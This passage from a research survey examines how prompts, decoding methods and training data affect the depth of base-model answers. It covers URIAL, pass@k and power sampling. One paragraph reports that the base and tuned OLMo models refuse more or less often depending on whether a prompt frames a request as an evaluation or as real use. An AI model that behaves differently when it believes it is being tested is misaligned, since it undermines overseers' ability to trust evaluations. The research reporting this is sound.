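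Reynolds and McDonell found a similar effect in French-to-English translation. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. With the prompt from the original GPT-3 paper and no demonstrations, the larger of the two GPT-3 models they tested scored 18.7. They then replaced that prompt with two labels, "French:" before the source sentence and "English:" where the translation should go. The score rose to 33.3, higher than the 27.9 that the original prompt achieved with ten demonstrations. The two labels obviously didn't teach the model French, so an evaluator with only the first score would have badly underrated its ability.

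How a prompt marks the end of an answer also matters, because it determines what the stopping rule keeps. Huang and colleagues gave the 70-billion-parameter model the system prompt with plain "Query:" and "Answer:" labels and no Markdown symbols. Its answers averaged eight words. In 161 of 200 cases, the model repeated the text from "Query:" onwards, and the program that cut the output at that point kept nothing. With the same prompt, the two smaller models' answers averaged 77 and 160 words.

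### Showing what an answer looks like

Demonstrations had by far the largest effect on depth. In Huang and colleagues' tests, every prompt with demonstrations had a better average score than every prompt without them, even when the smallest model was given demonstrations and the largest was not. Adding the system prompt to the demonstrations did almost nothing for the largest model, and it made the smallest model's answers safer but slightly less factual and helpful. The restyled answers therefore probably account for most of URIAL's improvement over plain demonstrations.

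Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tested what it is about the demonstrations that helps. They used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions with one follow-up each, which GPT-4 scores out of 10. These are the scores on the opening questions for two base models:

| Demonstrations in the prompt | Mistral-7B-v0.2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
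|---|---|---|
| None | 6.52 | 6.25 |
| Three questions without answers | 5.90 | 4.48 |
| Three answers without questions | 6.94 | 6.83 |
| Questions with answers to other questions of the same type | 6.24 | 6.26 |
| Questions with answers of a different type | 4.13 | 3.73 |
| Questions with their own answers | 6.99 | 6.95 |

Showing the models three answers without their questions worked almost as well as showing them three complete demonstrations, so nearly all of the gain came from seeing what a good answer looks like rather than how it relates to its question. Mismatched questions and answers made the results worse, especially when the answer was of the wrong type, such as an answer about history paired with a coding question. A base model continues the pattern in its prompt, so examples whose answers ignore their questions can lead it to do the same. Jurafsky and Martin's observation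 that wrong demonstrations can still improve results therefore doesn't carry over to open-ended questions.

The style of the example answers in a prompt can change the length of a model's answers without changing their depth. When Huang and colleagues replaced URIAL's example answers with ones written by GPT-4, the average answer from Llama-2-7B grew from 212 words to 406, but its depth score fell slightly, from 3.68 to 3.61, and factuality barely changed. With the 70-billion-parameter model, the same change added only 13 words and raised depth from 4.33 to 4.46. This is what one would expect if the smaller model could imitate the look of a long answer but had little more content to add.

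A single sentence in the prompt can affect a model's answers. URIAL's answer about torturing a friend contains an explicit refusal, while GPT-4's version only steers the reader towards calmer options. With GPT-4's version, 58 of the 7-billion-parameter model's 100 answers to safety questions got full marks. When Huang and colleagues added the refusal sentence to that version and changed nothing else, the number rose to 67, and the average answer to these questions shrank from 282 words to 221.

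Han's experiment gives some idea of how much of the benefit comes from the content of demonstrations. Llama-2-13B answered 300 prompts, five times each, and GPT-4 compared the answers with those of text-davinci-003, a tuned OpenAI model. The base model won 11.4% of the comparisons when given the prompts alone, 62.9% with about eleven demonstrations drawn at random from a pool of more than 9,000, and 78.4% with about nine chosen for their similarity to the prompt. Random demonstrations rarely contain anything about the question, so at least three-quarters of the total gain came from something other than relevant content. The rest may have come from facts in the similar examples, or from those examples showing a more suitable kind of answer.

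In one case, Han asked for a poem to help someone remember the first ten chemical elements. The retrieved demonstrations were about poems or about elements, but never both. One sample from the 13-billion-parameter model was a rhyming poem that covered all ten elements, and another was just a list of their names. Both samples came from the same model and prompt, so the list alone would have been misleading evidence about whether the model could write the poem.

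Demonstrations can also lower a model's score. When Reynolds and McDonell added one worked translation to their colon prompt, the larger model's score fell from 33.3 to 27.6. They found from its output that the model had treated the example as an earlier part of the same story. With ten examples, the score rose to 33.4, about the same as with none. Reynolds and McDonell concluded that demonstrations often serve to locate a task the model has already learned, and that a clear label can do this just as well. They tested only translation, where the labels fully describe what the user wants, whereas a two-word label can't describe the desired depth of an explanation as precisely.

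### Describing the writer

A prompt can describe the person who is supposed to be answering. Reynolds and McDonell tried introducing the translation as the work of a "masterful French translator" who translates "flawlessly". The smaller GPT-3 model scored 26.5, three points more than with the colon prompt. The larger model scored 32.9, slightly less than with the colon prompt. Both scores were far higher than with the original prompt, but for the larger model the labels alone were enough to produce the gain. The Professor Smith introduction had a larger effect on TruthfulQA, perhaps because careful and careless authors differ more in what they say about popular myths than in how they translate a sentence.

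The most elaborate description comes from *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), an early Anthropic paper. Its 4,600-word prompt contained 14 invented conversations between a person and an AI assistant. Two of the researchers wrote it informally, before they had built any tests. The text, which jareddk published in *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*, begins by describing the assistant as helpful, polite, honest and "humble-but-knowledgeable", among other things.

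The assistant in these conversations doesn't always answer at length. When someone asks whether it is important to add salt when making spaghetti, it first asks whether they mean the cooking water. It responds to a question about the Bangladeshi election of June 1996 by suggesting that the person look it up, and gives details only when pressed. A good answer under this prompt may be short, so the experiments test more generally whether a framing can change the quality of a model's behaviour.

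Askell and colleagues tested a prompt made up of 14 conversations with an assistant. They wrote about 200 test items on helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and related qualities, each with a better and a worse reply, and found that the prompt made models assign more probability to the better replies. Harmlessness improved too, although the assistant never refuses a dangerous request in those conversations. The models had apparently picked up a character from the text and extended it to new situations, as the mixture account would predict. The prompt had only a slight effect on the largest models' TruthfulQA scores, and demonstrations taken from TruthfulQA itself helped much more.

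On two sets of Python problems, the same prompt made models with fewer than 13 billion parameters write worse code, while the 13- and 52-billion-parameter models wrote better code. Askell and colleagues suggest that the long prompt confused the smaller models. If so, a test that uses one elaborate prompt for every model will exaggerate the difference between small and large models.

People who chatted with the models preferred the full prompt to a version containing only one conversation. Askell and colleagues left out a model without a prompt because it would have been very unlikely to keep to the dialogue format or to stop in the right place. The ratings therefore can't show how much of the prompt's benefit came from the format and how much from the assistant's character.

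### Naming the source

A web address at the top of a page is similar to the heading in the invented example of forum comments and reference articles, because it indicates the kind of document without giving any information about the answer. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models to use such labels. They included the name of the website with each document for the first 90% of training, then left it out for the last 10% so that the models would also work without it. They cite earlier work on steering a model with labels, including a 2019 paper on CTRL, a model that learned to write in different styles according to a code at the start of the text.

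After training, the researchers put different addresses in front of multiple-choice questions, without any demonstrations. The model had 1.6 billion parameters. These are its percentages of correct answers on two of the four tests:

| Address before the question | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| boards.4chan.org, an anonymous message board | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| www.factmonster.com, a trivia site | 60.9 | 52.4 |

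This is the cleanest comparison of a careful source with a careless one, because the two prompts differ only in the address. Neither address contains the answer to any question, and the researchers didn't change the model between tests. On CommonsenseQA, the model scored 7.3 percentage points higher with the trivia site's address than with the message board's. The gap was smaller on the other tests, and each test had only 1,000 questions, so differences of a point or so may be due to chance. On the two tests in the table, the model's score without an address was much closer to its score with the message board's address than to its score with the trivia site's. On the other two, it was about midway between them or closer to the trivia site score.

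But this model had seen such labels throughout most of its training. In a second experiment, with five demonstrations in the prompt, Gao and colleagues also tested a model with ordinary training. They invented a web address to suit each of ten tests, such as factquizmaster.com. With the addresses, the specially trained model's average score rose from 56.7 to 57.2, while the ordinary model's was essentially unchanged, going from 55.7 to 55.8. Perhaps an ordinary base model has not learned to connect an address with the text that follows it, or perhaps the five demonstrations had already made the kind of text clear.

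The first explanation can't be complete, because an address did affect the ordinary model's tone. An automatic classifier rated the model's free writing as less toxic when it followed Wikipedia's address than when it had no text before it. The effect was larger in the specially trained model. These experiments do not show whether addresses make answers longer, since the benchmark questions only required choosing among given options.

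Training with labels may also make a model more dependent on them. This matters for short questions with no framing, which give the model the least information about the kind of text it is continuing. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) examined this with artificial languages, where the researchers controlled the hidden structure of every text. Models trained with labels did better on tasks with long prompts but not on those with short ones. The researchers suggest that a model with access to labels gets less practice at working out the kind of text from a few words. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports a similar result on real text. Training with web addresses improved scores when the prompt included five demonstrations but not when it had none.

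### Where prompting falls short of fine-tuning

Lin and colleagues' results suggested that, with a strong base model, a good prompt could replace post-training. Zhao and colleagues tested URIAL on more models and found that this was usually not so. Their MT-Bench scores include these:

| Base model | Opening question, URIAL | Opening question, tuned | Follow-up, URIAL | Follow-up, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
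| Llama-2-70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral-7B-v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.95 | 8.27 | 5.31 | 7.73 |
| Llama-3-70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

URIAL beat the tuned version on opening questions only for Llama-2-70B and Mistral-7B-v0.1, both of which Lin and colleagues had used. From Llama-2-70B to Llama-3-70B, the tuned model's score on opening questions rose by about 1.6 points, while the score with URIAL rose by 0.1. Post-training may have improved more than the base models did. Or the newer base models may have improved a great deal, and a fixed prompt brings out less of what they can do.

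The results on follow-up questions somewhat support the second possibility. URIAL's demonstrations each contain one question and one answer, so they never show a conversation continuing. When Zhao and colleagues extended them to two rounds, the follow-up score of Llama-3.1-8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44. Another version kept the original one-round demonstrations and added three two-round examples from a different collection under a separate heading. With that prompt the model scored 6.71, which closed more than half of the gap to the tuned model without any training.

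Adding random high-quality demonstrations raised scores on opening questions until there were between 10 and 30, after which the scores levelled off. Searching for the best examples worked better, raising Llama-3.1-8B's score on these questions from 6.95 to 7.81, compared with 8.27 for the tuned version. The search tested 100 candidates for the fourth demonstration, kept the best, and repeated the process with a smaller pool for the fifth and sixth. Because it chose examples by their results on the same 80 questions, part of the gain may be luck. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate set of 805 instructions, the model's win rate against a stronger model rose only from 7.3% to 8.2%.

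The decoding method had a surprisingly large effect on the base model's scores. Lin and colleagues had used greedy decoding with a repetition penalty, which prevents loops by lowering the probability of tokens that have already appeared. With similar settings, Zhao and colleagues found that Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on opening questions without demonstrations and 7.00 with URIAL. At higher temperatures, the base model without demonstrations did much worse, while the tuned model did about equally well under all settings. Researchers who tested the base model without demonstrations under unsuitable settings would therefore credit the prompt with an improvement that better decoding could have provided.

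Scores from different studies are hard to compare for the same reason. Llama-2-7B with URIAL averaged 4.83 on MT-Bench in Zhao and colleagues' table and 3.35 in Huang and colleagues'. Both studies nominally used the same prompt, so something else in the set-up must have caused the difference.

The style of answer that URIAL encourages does not help on every task. IFEval checks whether a reply follows explicit instructions, such as those about format. Huang and colleagues found that URIAL lowered Llama-2-7B's IFEval score from 26.5 to 20.6 and left the 70-billion-parameter model's score almost unchanged, at about 31. The tuned models scored between 41 and 46. The smaller model probably copied the style of the demonstrations even when the user had asked for something else.

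On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that mostly have brief answers, Llama-2-70B was right 42.2% of the time when given only the question, 34.3% with URIAL and 29.4% in its tuned version. Huang and colleagues concluded that both prompting and fine-tuning can weaken a model's use of its knowledge. But they counted an answer as correct only if the right name or fact appeared in the first sentence. URIAL's examples all begin with a greeting, and a model that imitates them may not reach the fact until its second sentence. Some of the apparent loss may therefore come from the scoring rule. A terse answer is the best format for this kind of test, so there is no reason to expect a fuller framing to raise the score.

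### Newer base models

Base models from 2025 and 2026 don't all give short answers by default. *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) compared the base and tuned versions of OLMo-3-7B on a set of requests that included harmful ones. The base model's outputs averaged 433 tokens and the tuned model's averaged 31. This difference doesn't show that the base model gave fuller answers, because the tuned model refused far more often, which takes only a line, and a base model may continue with unrelated text after it has answered.

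Framing still changes what the newer model does. The researchers presented the same requests as part of an internal safety evaluation, as coming from real users, or with no such context. The base model refused about 11 percentage points more often in the real-use framing than in either of the others. The tuned model was instead more cautious when the prompt mentioned an evaluation. With only 20 requests, the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but the contrast suggests that post-training can reverse the effect of a framing as well as strengthen or weaken it. The prompt that works best for a base model may therefore be a poor choice for its tuned version.

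Models of similar age can also differ under the same conditions. *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026) compares sample answers from base versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 and Meta's Llama 3. The Qwen3 models wrote informative answers with numbered steps, much like URIAL's demonstrations. The Llama 3 models often repeated general definitions or echoed the prompt. A handful of examples can't show how common either behaviour is. If the difference is typical, some newer base models give by default the organised answers that Llama 2 gave only after three demonstrations, so a long prompt will help them less.

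## Sampling experiments: what the model says over many attempts

If a base model can give a fuller answer than its short ones, and that answer has a reasonable probability, it should appear when the model answers the same question several times or when another decoding method picks the tokens. Most of these experiments use mathematics problems, because a program can check the result. For these problems, a fuller answer works through the steps before giving a number.

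### Five answers to the same question

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, used open questions instead. They compared three set-ups of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2: the base model with only headings for the query and the answer, the base model with the URIAL prompt, and the tuned chat model. They asked 434 questions that technically allowed a yes-or-no answer but concerned disputed topics, such as whether Pluto is a planet. They also asked 50 open-ended questions with several good answers each, such as how to manage one's time. GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5.

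| Questions | Set-up | Average words | Factuality | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 434 yes-or-no | Base, headings only | 37 | 2.30 | 1.49 |
| 434 yes-or-no | Base, URIAL | 203 | 3.64 | 3.18 |
| 434 yes-or-no | Chat model | 412 | 4.26 | 4.48 |
| 50 open-ended | Base, headings only | 149 | 3.43 | 2.36 |
| 50 open-ended | Base, URIAL | 261 | 4.56 | 3.46 |
| 50 open-ended | Chat model | 552 | 4.62 | 4.72 |

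When asked about Pluto, the base model wrote only "Pluto is NOT a planet." With URIAL, it correctly gave the official definition of a planet and the year astronomers reclassified Pluto, but it also falsely claimed that Pluto's gravity is too weak to make it round. Longer answers were not always more accurate across models, either. GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 98 words on the yes-or-no questions and scored 4.65 for factuality, higher than the chat model, which averaged 412 words.

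Lake and colleagues then looked for useful material in the base model's answers that the chat model left out. For each chat answer to an open-ended question, they drew five base answers at a temperature of 0.5. They measured each base answer's word overlap with the chat answer by dividing the number of distinct word stems that appear in both by the number that appear in either. GPT-4 rated how much of each base answer's information was missing from the chat answer and how helpful the base answer was.

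Base answers with a lot of new material were mostly unhelpful, and the helpful base answers mostly made points the chat answer already covered. For each yes-or-no question, GPT-4 sorted five answers from each model by the side they took. Most base answers argued for one side. The chat model presented both sides much more often, and its five answers agreed with one another more.

From these results, Lake and colleagues concluded that one tuned answer gathers useful points scattered over several base answers. The result on sides fits this, since a "yes" in one draw and a "no" in another can become a single answer that discusses both. But the coverage test only checks whether the chat answer contains what the base answers contain, so a chat answer could pass while also including many points that no base answer mentioned. This is likely on the yes-or-no questions, because five 37-word base answers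 add up to 185 words, less than half the length of one chat answer. On the open-ended questions, five base answers add up to 745 words, which could hold all the points in a 552-word chat answer.

### Do hints about the content give too much away?

The second study by Lake and colleagues tested the missing direction, by trying to get the base model to reproduce the chat model's answers. They varied the prompt, drew five base answers to each question and kept the one whose words overlapped most with the chat answer. These are the results for the yes-or-no questions:

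| Material in the prompt | Best overlap | Factuality | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headings only | 0.11 | 2.30 | 1.49 |
| URIAL, with answers written by people | 0.24 | 3.64 | 3.18 |
| URIAL's questions, with the chat model's answers | 0.26 | 4.01 | 3.77 |
| Three similar questions, with the chat model's answers | 0.27 | 4.02 | 4.00 |
| URIAL's questions, with the chat model's answers and content hints | 0.31 | 4.09 | 3.99 |

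Two chat answers to the same question had an average overlap of 0.36. The gap was even smaller on the open-ended questions, where the best hinted answers had an overlap of 0.33, compared with 0.34 for two chat answers. Lake and colleagues concluded that a base model can produce answers about as similar to the chat model's as those are to each other. This comparison favours the base model because it compares the best of five base answers with an average pair of chat answers. The average hinted answer to a yes-or-no question had an overlap of only 0.25.

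The hints are a bigger problem because they supply much of the content that the test should measure. GPT-4 wrote each hint by summarising the chat model's answer to the same question the base model would receive, with instructions to include everything someone would need to write a similar answer.

One case suggests that the base model took content from the hints. Asked whether the entropy of the universe always increases, the chat model described a machine that burns fuel and made the dubious claim that the fuel's entropy falls. The base model's hinted answer described the same machine and repeated the claim. Without a hint, the base model used other examples, including a freezing glass of water and a pendulum. The fuel example presumably came from the summary.

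The main result holds without the hints. Prompts with no summary raised the overlap from 0.11 to 0.27, four-fifths of the total rise. Factuality and depth were almost the same with and without hints. The similar questions might have supplied some relevant facts, but three questions drawn at random also gave an overlap of 0.27. So most of the fuller content didn't depend on telling the model what to write, although the evidence comes from GPT-4's grades and from models with only 7 billion parameters.

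### Branching on the first token

A change of decoding method can test the same thing without demonstrations or hints. Wang and Zhou (2024), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning without Prompting*, gave base models nothing but "Q:", a question and "A:". Their method then had four steps:

1. The program lists the ten most likely first tokens of the answer.
2. It starts a separate answer from each of them.
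3. It completes every answer by greedy decoding.
4. It chooses the answer whose final result the model produced with the most confidence.

Confidence here means the gap between the most likely token and the runner-up, averaged over the tokens of the final result:

Δ = (1/n) Σ [ p(most likely token) − p(second most likely token) ], summed over the n tokens of the result

One question was about a customer who buys 16 glasses at $5 each, with every second glass at 60% of that price. Greedy decoding on PaLM-2 Large, a Google model, gave "$60.00" and nothing else. Starting from the tenth most likely first token, the same model multiplied 16 by 5, subtracted the discount on eight glasses and reached the correct $64. The model's confidence in this answer was 0.994, compared with 0.029 for the greedy answer.

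Another question was whether Nicolas Cage was born in an even or an odd year, and the model's greedy answer was "odd". When it started from the fourth most likely first token instead, it answered "1964, an even year." The model could therefore produce the birth year, but its greedy answer did not state it.

On GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, these were the percentages of correct answers:

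| Method | Mistral-7B | PaLM-2 Large |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 9.9 | 34.8 |
| Majority vote over ten ordinary samples | 12.9 | 40.6 |
| Ten first tokens, most confident result | 25.1 | 63.2 |
| A prompt that asks for reasoning in steps | 17.5 | 75.1 |

The tuned version of PaLM-2 Large scored 67.8%, so changing the decoding closed most of the gap without any training. Branching doesn't bring out all of the model's ability, though. In the last row, simply asking the larger model for steps scored higher than branching did.

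Ordinary sampling helped much less because the models strongly tended to begin with a direct answer. If, for illustration, the first tokens that lead to worked reasoning had a total probability of 2%, ten ordinary samples would have only an 18% chance of including one of them. Branching would include every such token that ranks in the top ten, however improbable it is. A few short samples are therefore weak evidence that a model cannot give a longer answer.

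The choice among the ten answers matters as much as the branching. On the first 100 GSM8K questions, taking the answer with the highest total probability gave 37% correct, worse than greedy decoding at 44%. Taking the most confident answer gave 72%, and in 88 of the 100 cases that answer contained worked reasoning. The program never consults the correct answers when it chooses, so the higher score must come from the model.

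Wang and Zhou suggest that models answer immediately because their pretraining text consists mostly of simpler questions. This is a version of the imitation claim, but Wang and Zhou didn't examine the training data to test it.

The branching method also has clear limits. In one task the model had to track whether a coin was heads up after several possible flips, where guessing would give 50% accuracy. Branching raised PaLM-2 Large's accuracy from 70% to 94% with two flips, but only from 53% to 57% with three and from 48% to 55% with four. The model wrote out the steps but lost track of the coin's state. In long arithmetic expressions it tended to work from left to right instead of following the order of operations. In general, correct reasoning turned up when a problem needed one or two steps and became hard to find at three or more. In these harder cases branching still found fuller answers,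 but their content was wrong, as one would expect if the model lacked the ability.

### Resampling towards likelier answers

Lowering the temperature makes each token choice more conservative, but it takes no account of where the choice leads. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed favouring whole answers that the base model finds likely. If p(x) is the probability of a complete answer x, their target is

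p_α(x) ∝ p(x)^α, with α = 4

Under the new target, an answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely. A simplified version of the paper's example shows how this differs from using a low temperature. There are three possible answers of two tokens each: "ab" with probability 0.4, and "ba" and "bb" with 0.3 each. At a temperature of 1/4, the program picks "b" first about five times as often as "a", because 0.6⁴ is about five times 0.4⁴. Under the new target, "a" comes first 61% of the time, because it leads to the single most likely answer. The new target can therefore favor a less likely first token if a likely continuation follows it.

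No program can compute this target directly, since it would have to add up every possible answer. Karan and Du approximate it. The model writes 192 tokens, and the program then picks a random point and has the model rewrite everything after it. A formula that compares the probabilities of the two versions decides whether to keep the new one. After ten such attempts, the model writes the next 192 tokens and the process repeats. For Qwen2.5-7B, an Alibaba base model, the percentages of correct answers were:

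| Method | MATH500 (competition mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | GPQA (science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Temperature of 1/4 | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| Resampling | 70.6 | 62.2 | 31.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |

Resampling came close to reinforcement learning in mathematics and beat it in programming, without training or an answer key, but it used nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Lowering the temperature alone, without extra computation, accounted for more than 60% of the gain in both. Much of the apparent weakness therefore came from the default temperature.

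The better answers were only slightly longer. On MATH500, the average answer from a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, grew from 600 to 679 tokens while accuracy rose from 49.6% to 74.8%. So a default set-up can understate a model's ability even when its answers are already long.

It is odd that the answers grew at all, because searching for the most probable complete answer normally favours short or empty ones. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) suggests that this happens because power samplers never get close to their target in practice. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to match the target much more closely, its answers became far too short.

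Talwar and colleagues also tried a simpler method that runs 16 answers in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps only the four most likely and copies them. It scored 70.0% on MATH500, compared with 70.6% for a more elaborate sampler with the same target as Karan and Du's. They conclude that the gains come from selecting text to which the model assigns high probability. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) disputes this because, in its tests, picking the most likely of 32 complete answers was consistently worse than power sampling. The way likelihood is measured may explain part of the disagreement. In Talwar and colleagues' tests, picking by total probability scored 62.6%, slightly below simply sampling at a low temperature, while picking by average probability per token scored 67.2%.

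The method also helps less on harder problems. Zhang, Lu and colleagues tested it on Qwen3-4B-Base in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026). On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 71.1% to 73.5%, a smaller gain than Karan and Du's, perhaps because the baseline already used a temperature of 0.6. On problems from AIME, a harder American school competition, resampling did not consistently help. The share of answers that never reached a final result rose from 12% to 22%.

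### Pass@k: counting a success in any of k attempts

In all these methods, the program has to settle on one answer without knowing which is right. Pass@k drops that requirement and gives credit if any of k answers is correct. Suppose that a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

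pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If a model answers a question correctly one time in twenty (p = 0.05), the chance that twenty attempts (k = 20) all fail is 0.95²⁰, or about 0.36. The chance of at least one correct answer, pass@20, is therefore about 0.64.

The formula applies to one question at a time, and using it on an average score gives wrong results. A model with p = 0.05 on every question has a pass@20 of 64%. If another model has p = 0.10 on half of the questions and no chance on the rest, its average single-answer score is also 5%, but its pass@20 is only 44%. Pass@k thus shows how many questions are within a model's reach, which the ordinary score does not. In practice, testers draw n answers to each question, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. They then compute

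1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain at least one correct answer.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used pass@k to compare base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a program can verify. Both versions received the same prompt without demonstrations. The trained models did better at k = 1 on every mathematics benchmark, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. At k = 128, the base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more of the problems in the Minerva benchmark than its trained counterpart. In another experiment, training raised the single-answer score from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 fell.

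Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already give. On the 2024 AIME problems, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. The exception was distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one. The distilled model stayed clearly above its base model as k increased, which shows that a high pass@k is not automatic and that the measure can detect a new ability.

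The number of attempts the base model needs to catch up varies. In Zhang and colleagues' tests on 120 AIME problems, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 43.3% at k = 64, against the trained model's 51.9%, and drew level only at k = 256. They also had the base model write answers with the trained model's token inserted wherever the two models' most likely tokens differed, which was at roughly 4% of positions. The average answer grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, and the single-answer score rose from 10% to 18%, almost as high as the trained model's 19%. Changing a few tokens can therefore change the whole answer, but the trained model supplied those tokens, so the result doesn't show that the base model could have found them.

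A high pass@k is of limited use to someone who doesn't know the right answer. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) points out that drawing more samples makes a correct solution more likely to appear but doesn't ensure that anyone selects it. In the question about the glasses, most of the printed answers gave the wrong total of $60, so a majority vote among them would have failed.

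### A comparison with two decoding methods

Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, measured pass@20 for eight pairs of base and tuned models. On GSM8K without demonstrations, the base version of Llama3-70B solved 90.8% of the problems, about 33 percentage points more than the tuned version. On a set of medical calculations, the base model scored higher in six of the eight pairs.

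These results can't show that the base models were better, because Munjal and colleagues branched on the first token for the base models but used ordinary repeated sampling for the tuned ones. Branching guarantees varied openings, whereas ordinary samples may all begin the same way, especially since further training can make a model's opening words more uniform. The formula for pass@k also doesn't apply to the branches, because they are not independent draws. Munjal and colleagues left a test with identical sampling to future work.

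There are other reasons for caution. With eight demonstrations, the tuned Llama3-70B solved 91.5% of the GSM8K problems instead of about 58%, which suggests that the prompt or the grading had lowered its score. On another mathematics test, the base version of Qwen3-14B led by 10.8 points under one grading program and by 0.8 under another. The two base models with the largest leads on the medical test come from different families but have identical scores in six of seven categories, which looks like a copying error. The study still supports the more modest claim that many base models, given varied openings and twenty attempts, produce correct solutions that a single default answer might not reveal.

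### Do many attempts reward luck?

With enough attempts, even guessing succeeds. Twenty random guesses at a question with four options have a 99.7% chance of including the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess has one chance in a thousand. Over 1,024 attempts, a sample size that Yue and colleagues consider realistic, random guessing still has a pass rate of 0.64, the same as a model with p = 0.05 has over twenty attempts. A model can also do better than random guessing without sound reasoning, because flawed work often leads to a plausible number.

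Checking the reasoning as well as the result can help show whether a correct answer was luck. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to GSM8K problems it solved in less than 5% of attempts. For 24 of the 25 problems, at least one answer had sound reasoning. The same was true of five out of six equally difficult AIME problems, after they set aside one unclear case. These samples are small, but they come from the problems where luck should matter most.

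*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reports that base models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning, but *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) found valid reasoning behind most correct answers when they were inspected by hand. The first finding is compatible with Yue and colleagues' count, since a problem can have many lucky answers and one sound one. For judging whether a model has an ability at all, one sound solution matters more than the proportion of lucky ones, provided the checker can recognise the sound solution.

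Reading thousands of solutions by hand is impractical, so the first of these two papers introduced CoT-Pass@K, which counts an answer only if a judge model also approves the reasoning. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tested such judges by planting errors in the reasoning and, separately, in the final results. Errors in the reasoning hardly changed how often the judges approved a solution. Two of the judges mainly responded to whether the reasoning and the result agreed, and they became more lenient again when the same wrong result appeared throughout the solution. CoT-Pass@K distinguished between answers from the Qwen2.5 base model in the original study, but it added almost nothing to pass@k on newer models.

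The other reply is to use tasks whose answers are hard to guess. A program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by luck, and Yue and colleagues found that the curves cross in programming as they do in mathematics. However, the starting models in their programming experiments had already been instruction-tuned, so this result supports the use of pass@k more than it supports any claim about base models.

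Long explanations are also hard to produce by luck. A model might name an energy source by chance, but an accurate paragraph about how geothermal power works requires dozens of words that fit together. As with health advice, these paragraphs are hard to grade, because a judge model that picks the best of a hundred may pick the one that best fits its own biases.

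## Training data: what it contains and what changes when it is edited

If short answers come from imitation, the training text must contain many short replies to questions. Outsiders can check this for open corpora, whose developers publish the text. Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Organize the Web*, sorted 200 billion tokens of web pages into 24 formats. The pages came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and had been through routine cleaning. A large language model labelled a sample, and a small classifier trained on those labels sorted the rest.

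The table shows the percentage of the text in some of these formats and how it changes when developers keep only the pages that score highest on one of two popular quality filters. FineWeb-Edu rates how educational a page is. DCLM-fasttext rates how closely a page resembles a reference collection made up mostly of GPT-4 conversations.

| Format | Cleaned corpus | After FineWeb-Edu | After DCLM-fasttext |
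|---|---|---|---|
| Personal blogs | 22.9 | 16.2 | 26.0 |
| Comment sections and discussion forums | 8.3 | 4.4 | 12.4 |
| Knowledge articles | 3.6 | 15.2 | 6.9 |
| Tutorials | 3.6 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Question-and-answer forums | 0.8 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Lists of frequently asked questions | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

Comments and forums outweigh knowledge articles by more than two to one in the cleaned corpus. FineWeb-Edu filtering reverses the balance, to more than three to one in favor of knowledge articles. Two base models trained on "web text" may therefore have had very different amounts of casual conversation in their training data.

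These percentages differ from the source weights in the mixture account, which apply only to texts that contain the question. They also measure tokens rather than answers. If a forum reply takes 50 tokens and an article's answer takes 500, the same amount of text holds ten times as many forum replies. Each page also gets a single label, so a blog post with twenty comments usually counts as a blog, and the table misses the replies in its comments. Short replies therefore probably make up a larger share of written answers than the table suggests.

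Forums are also a source of knowledge. Wettig and colleagues trained 512 very small models on different mixtures of formats to predict which mixture would work best for a given test. For MMLU, a test of exam questions on many subjects, the mixture predicted to work best had three times the usual share of question-and-answer forums. For HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, the mixture predicted to work best had less than the usual share. Forum pages may help with MMLU because of the facts in them or because their layout resembles the test's, and this experiment can't separate the two.

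### Filters that remove short replies

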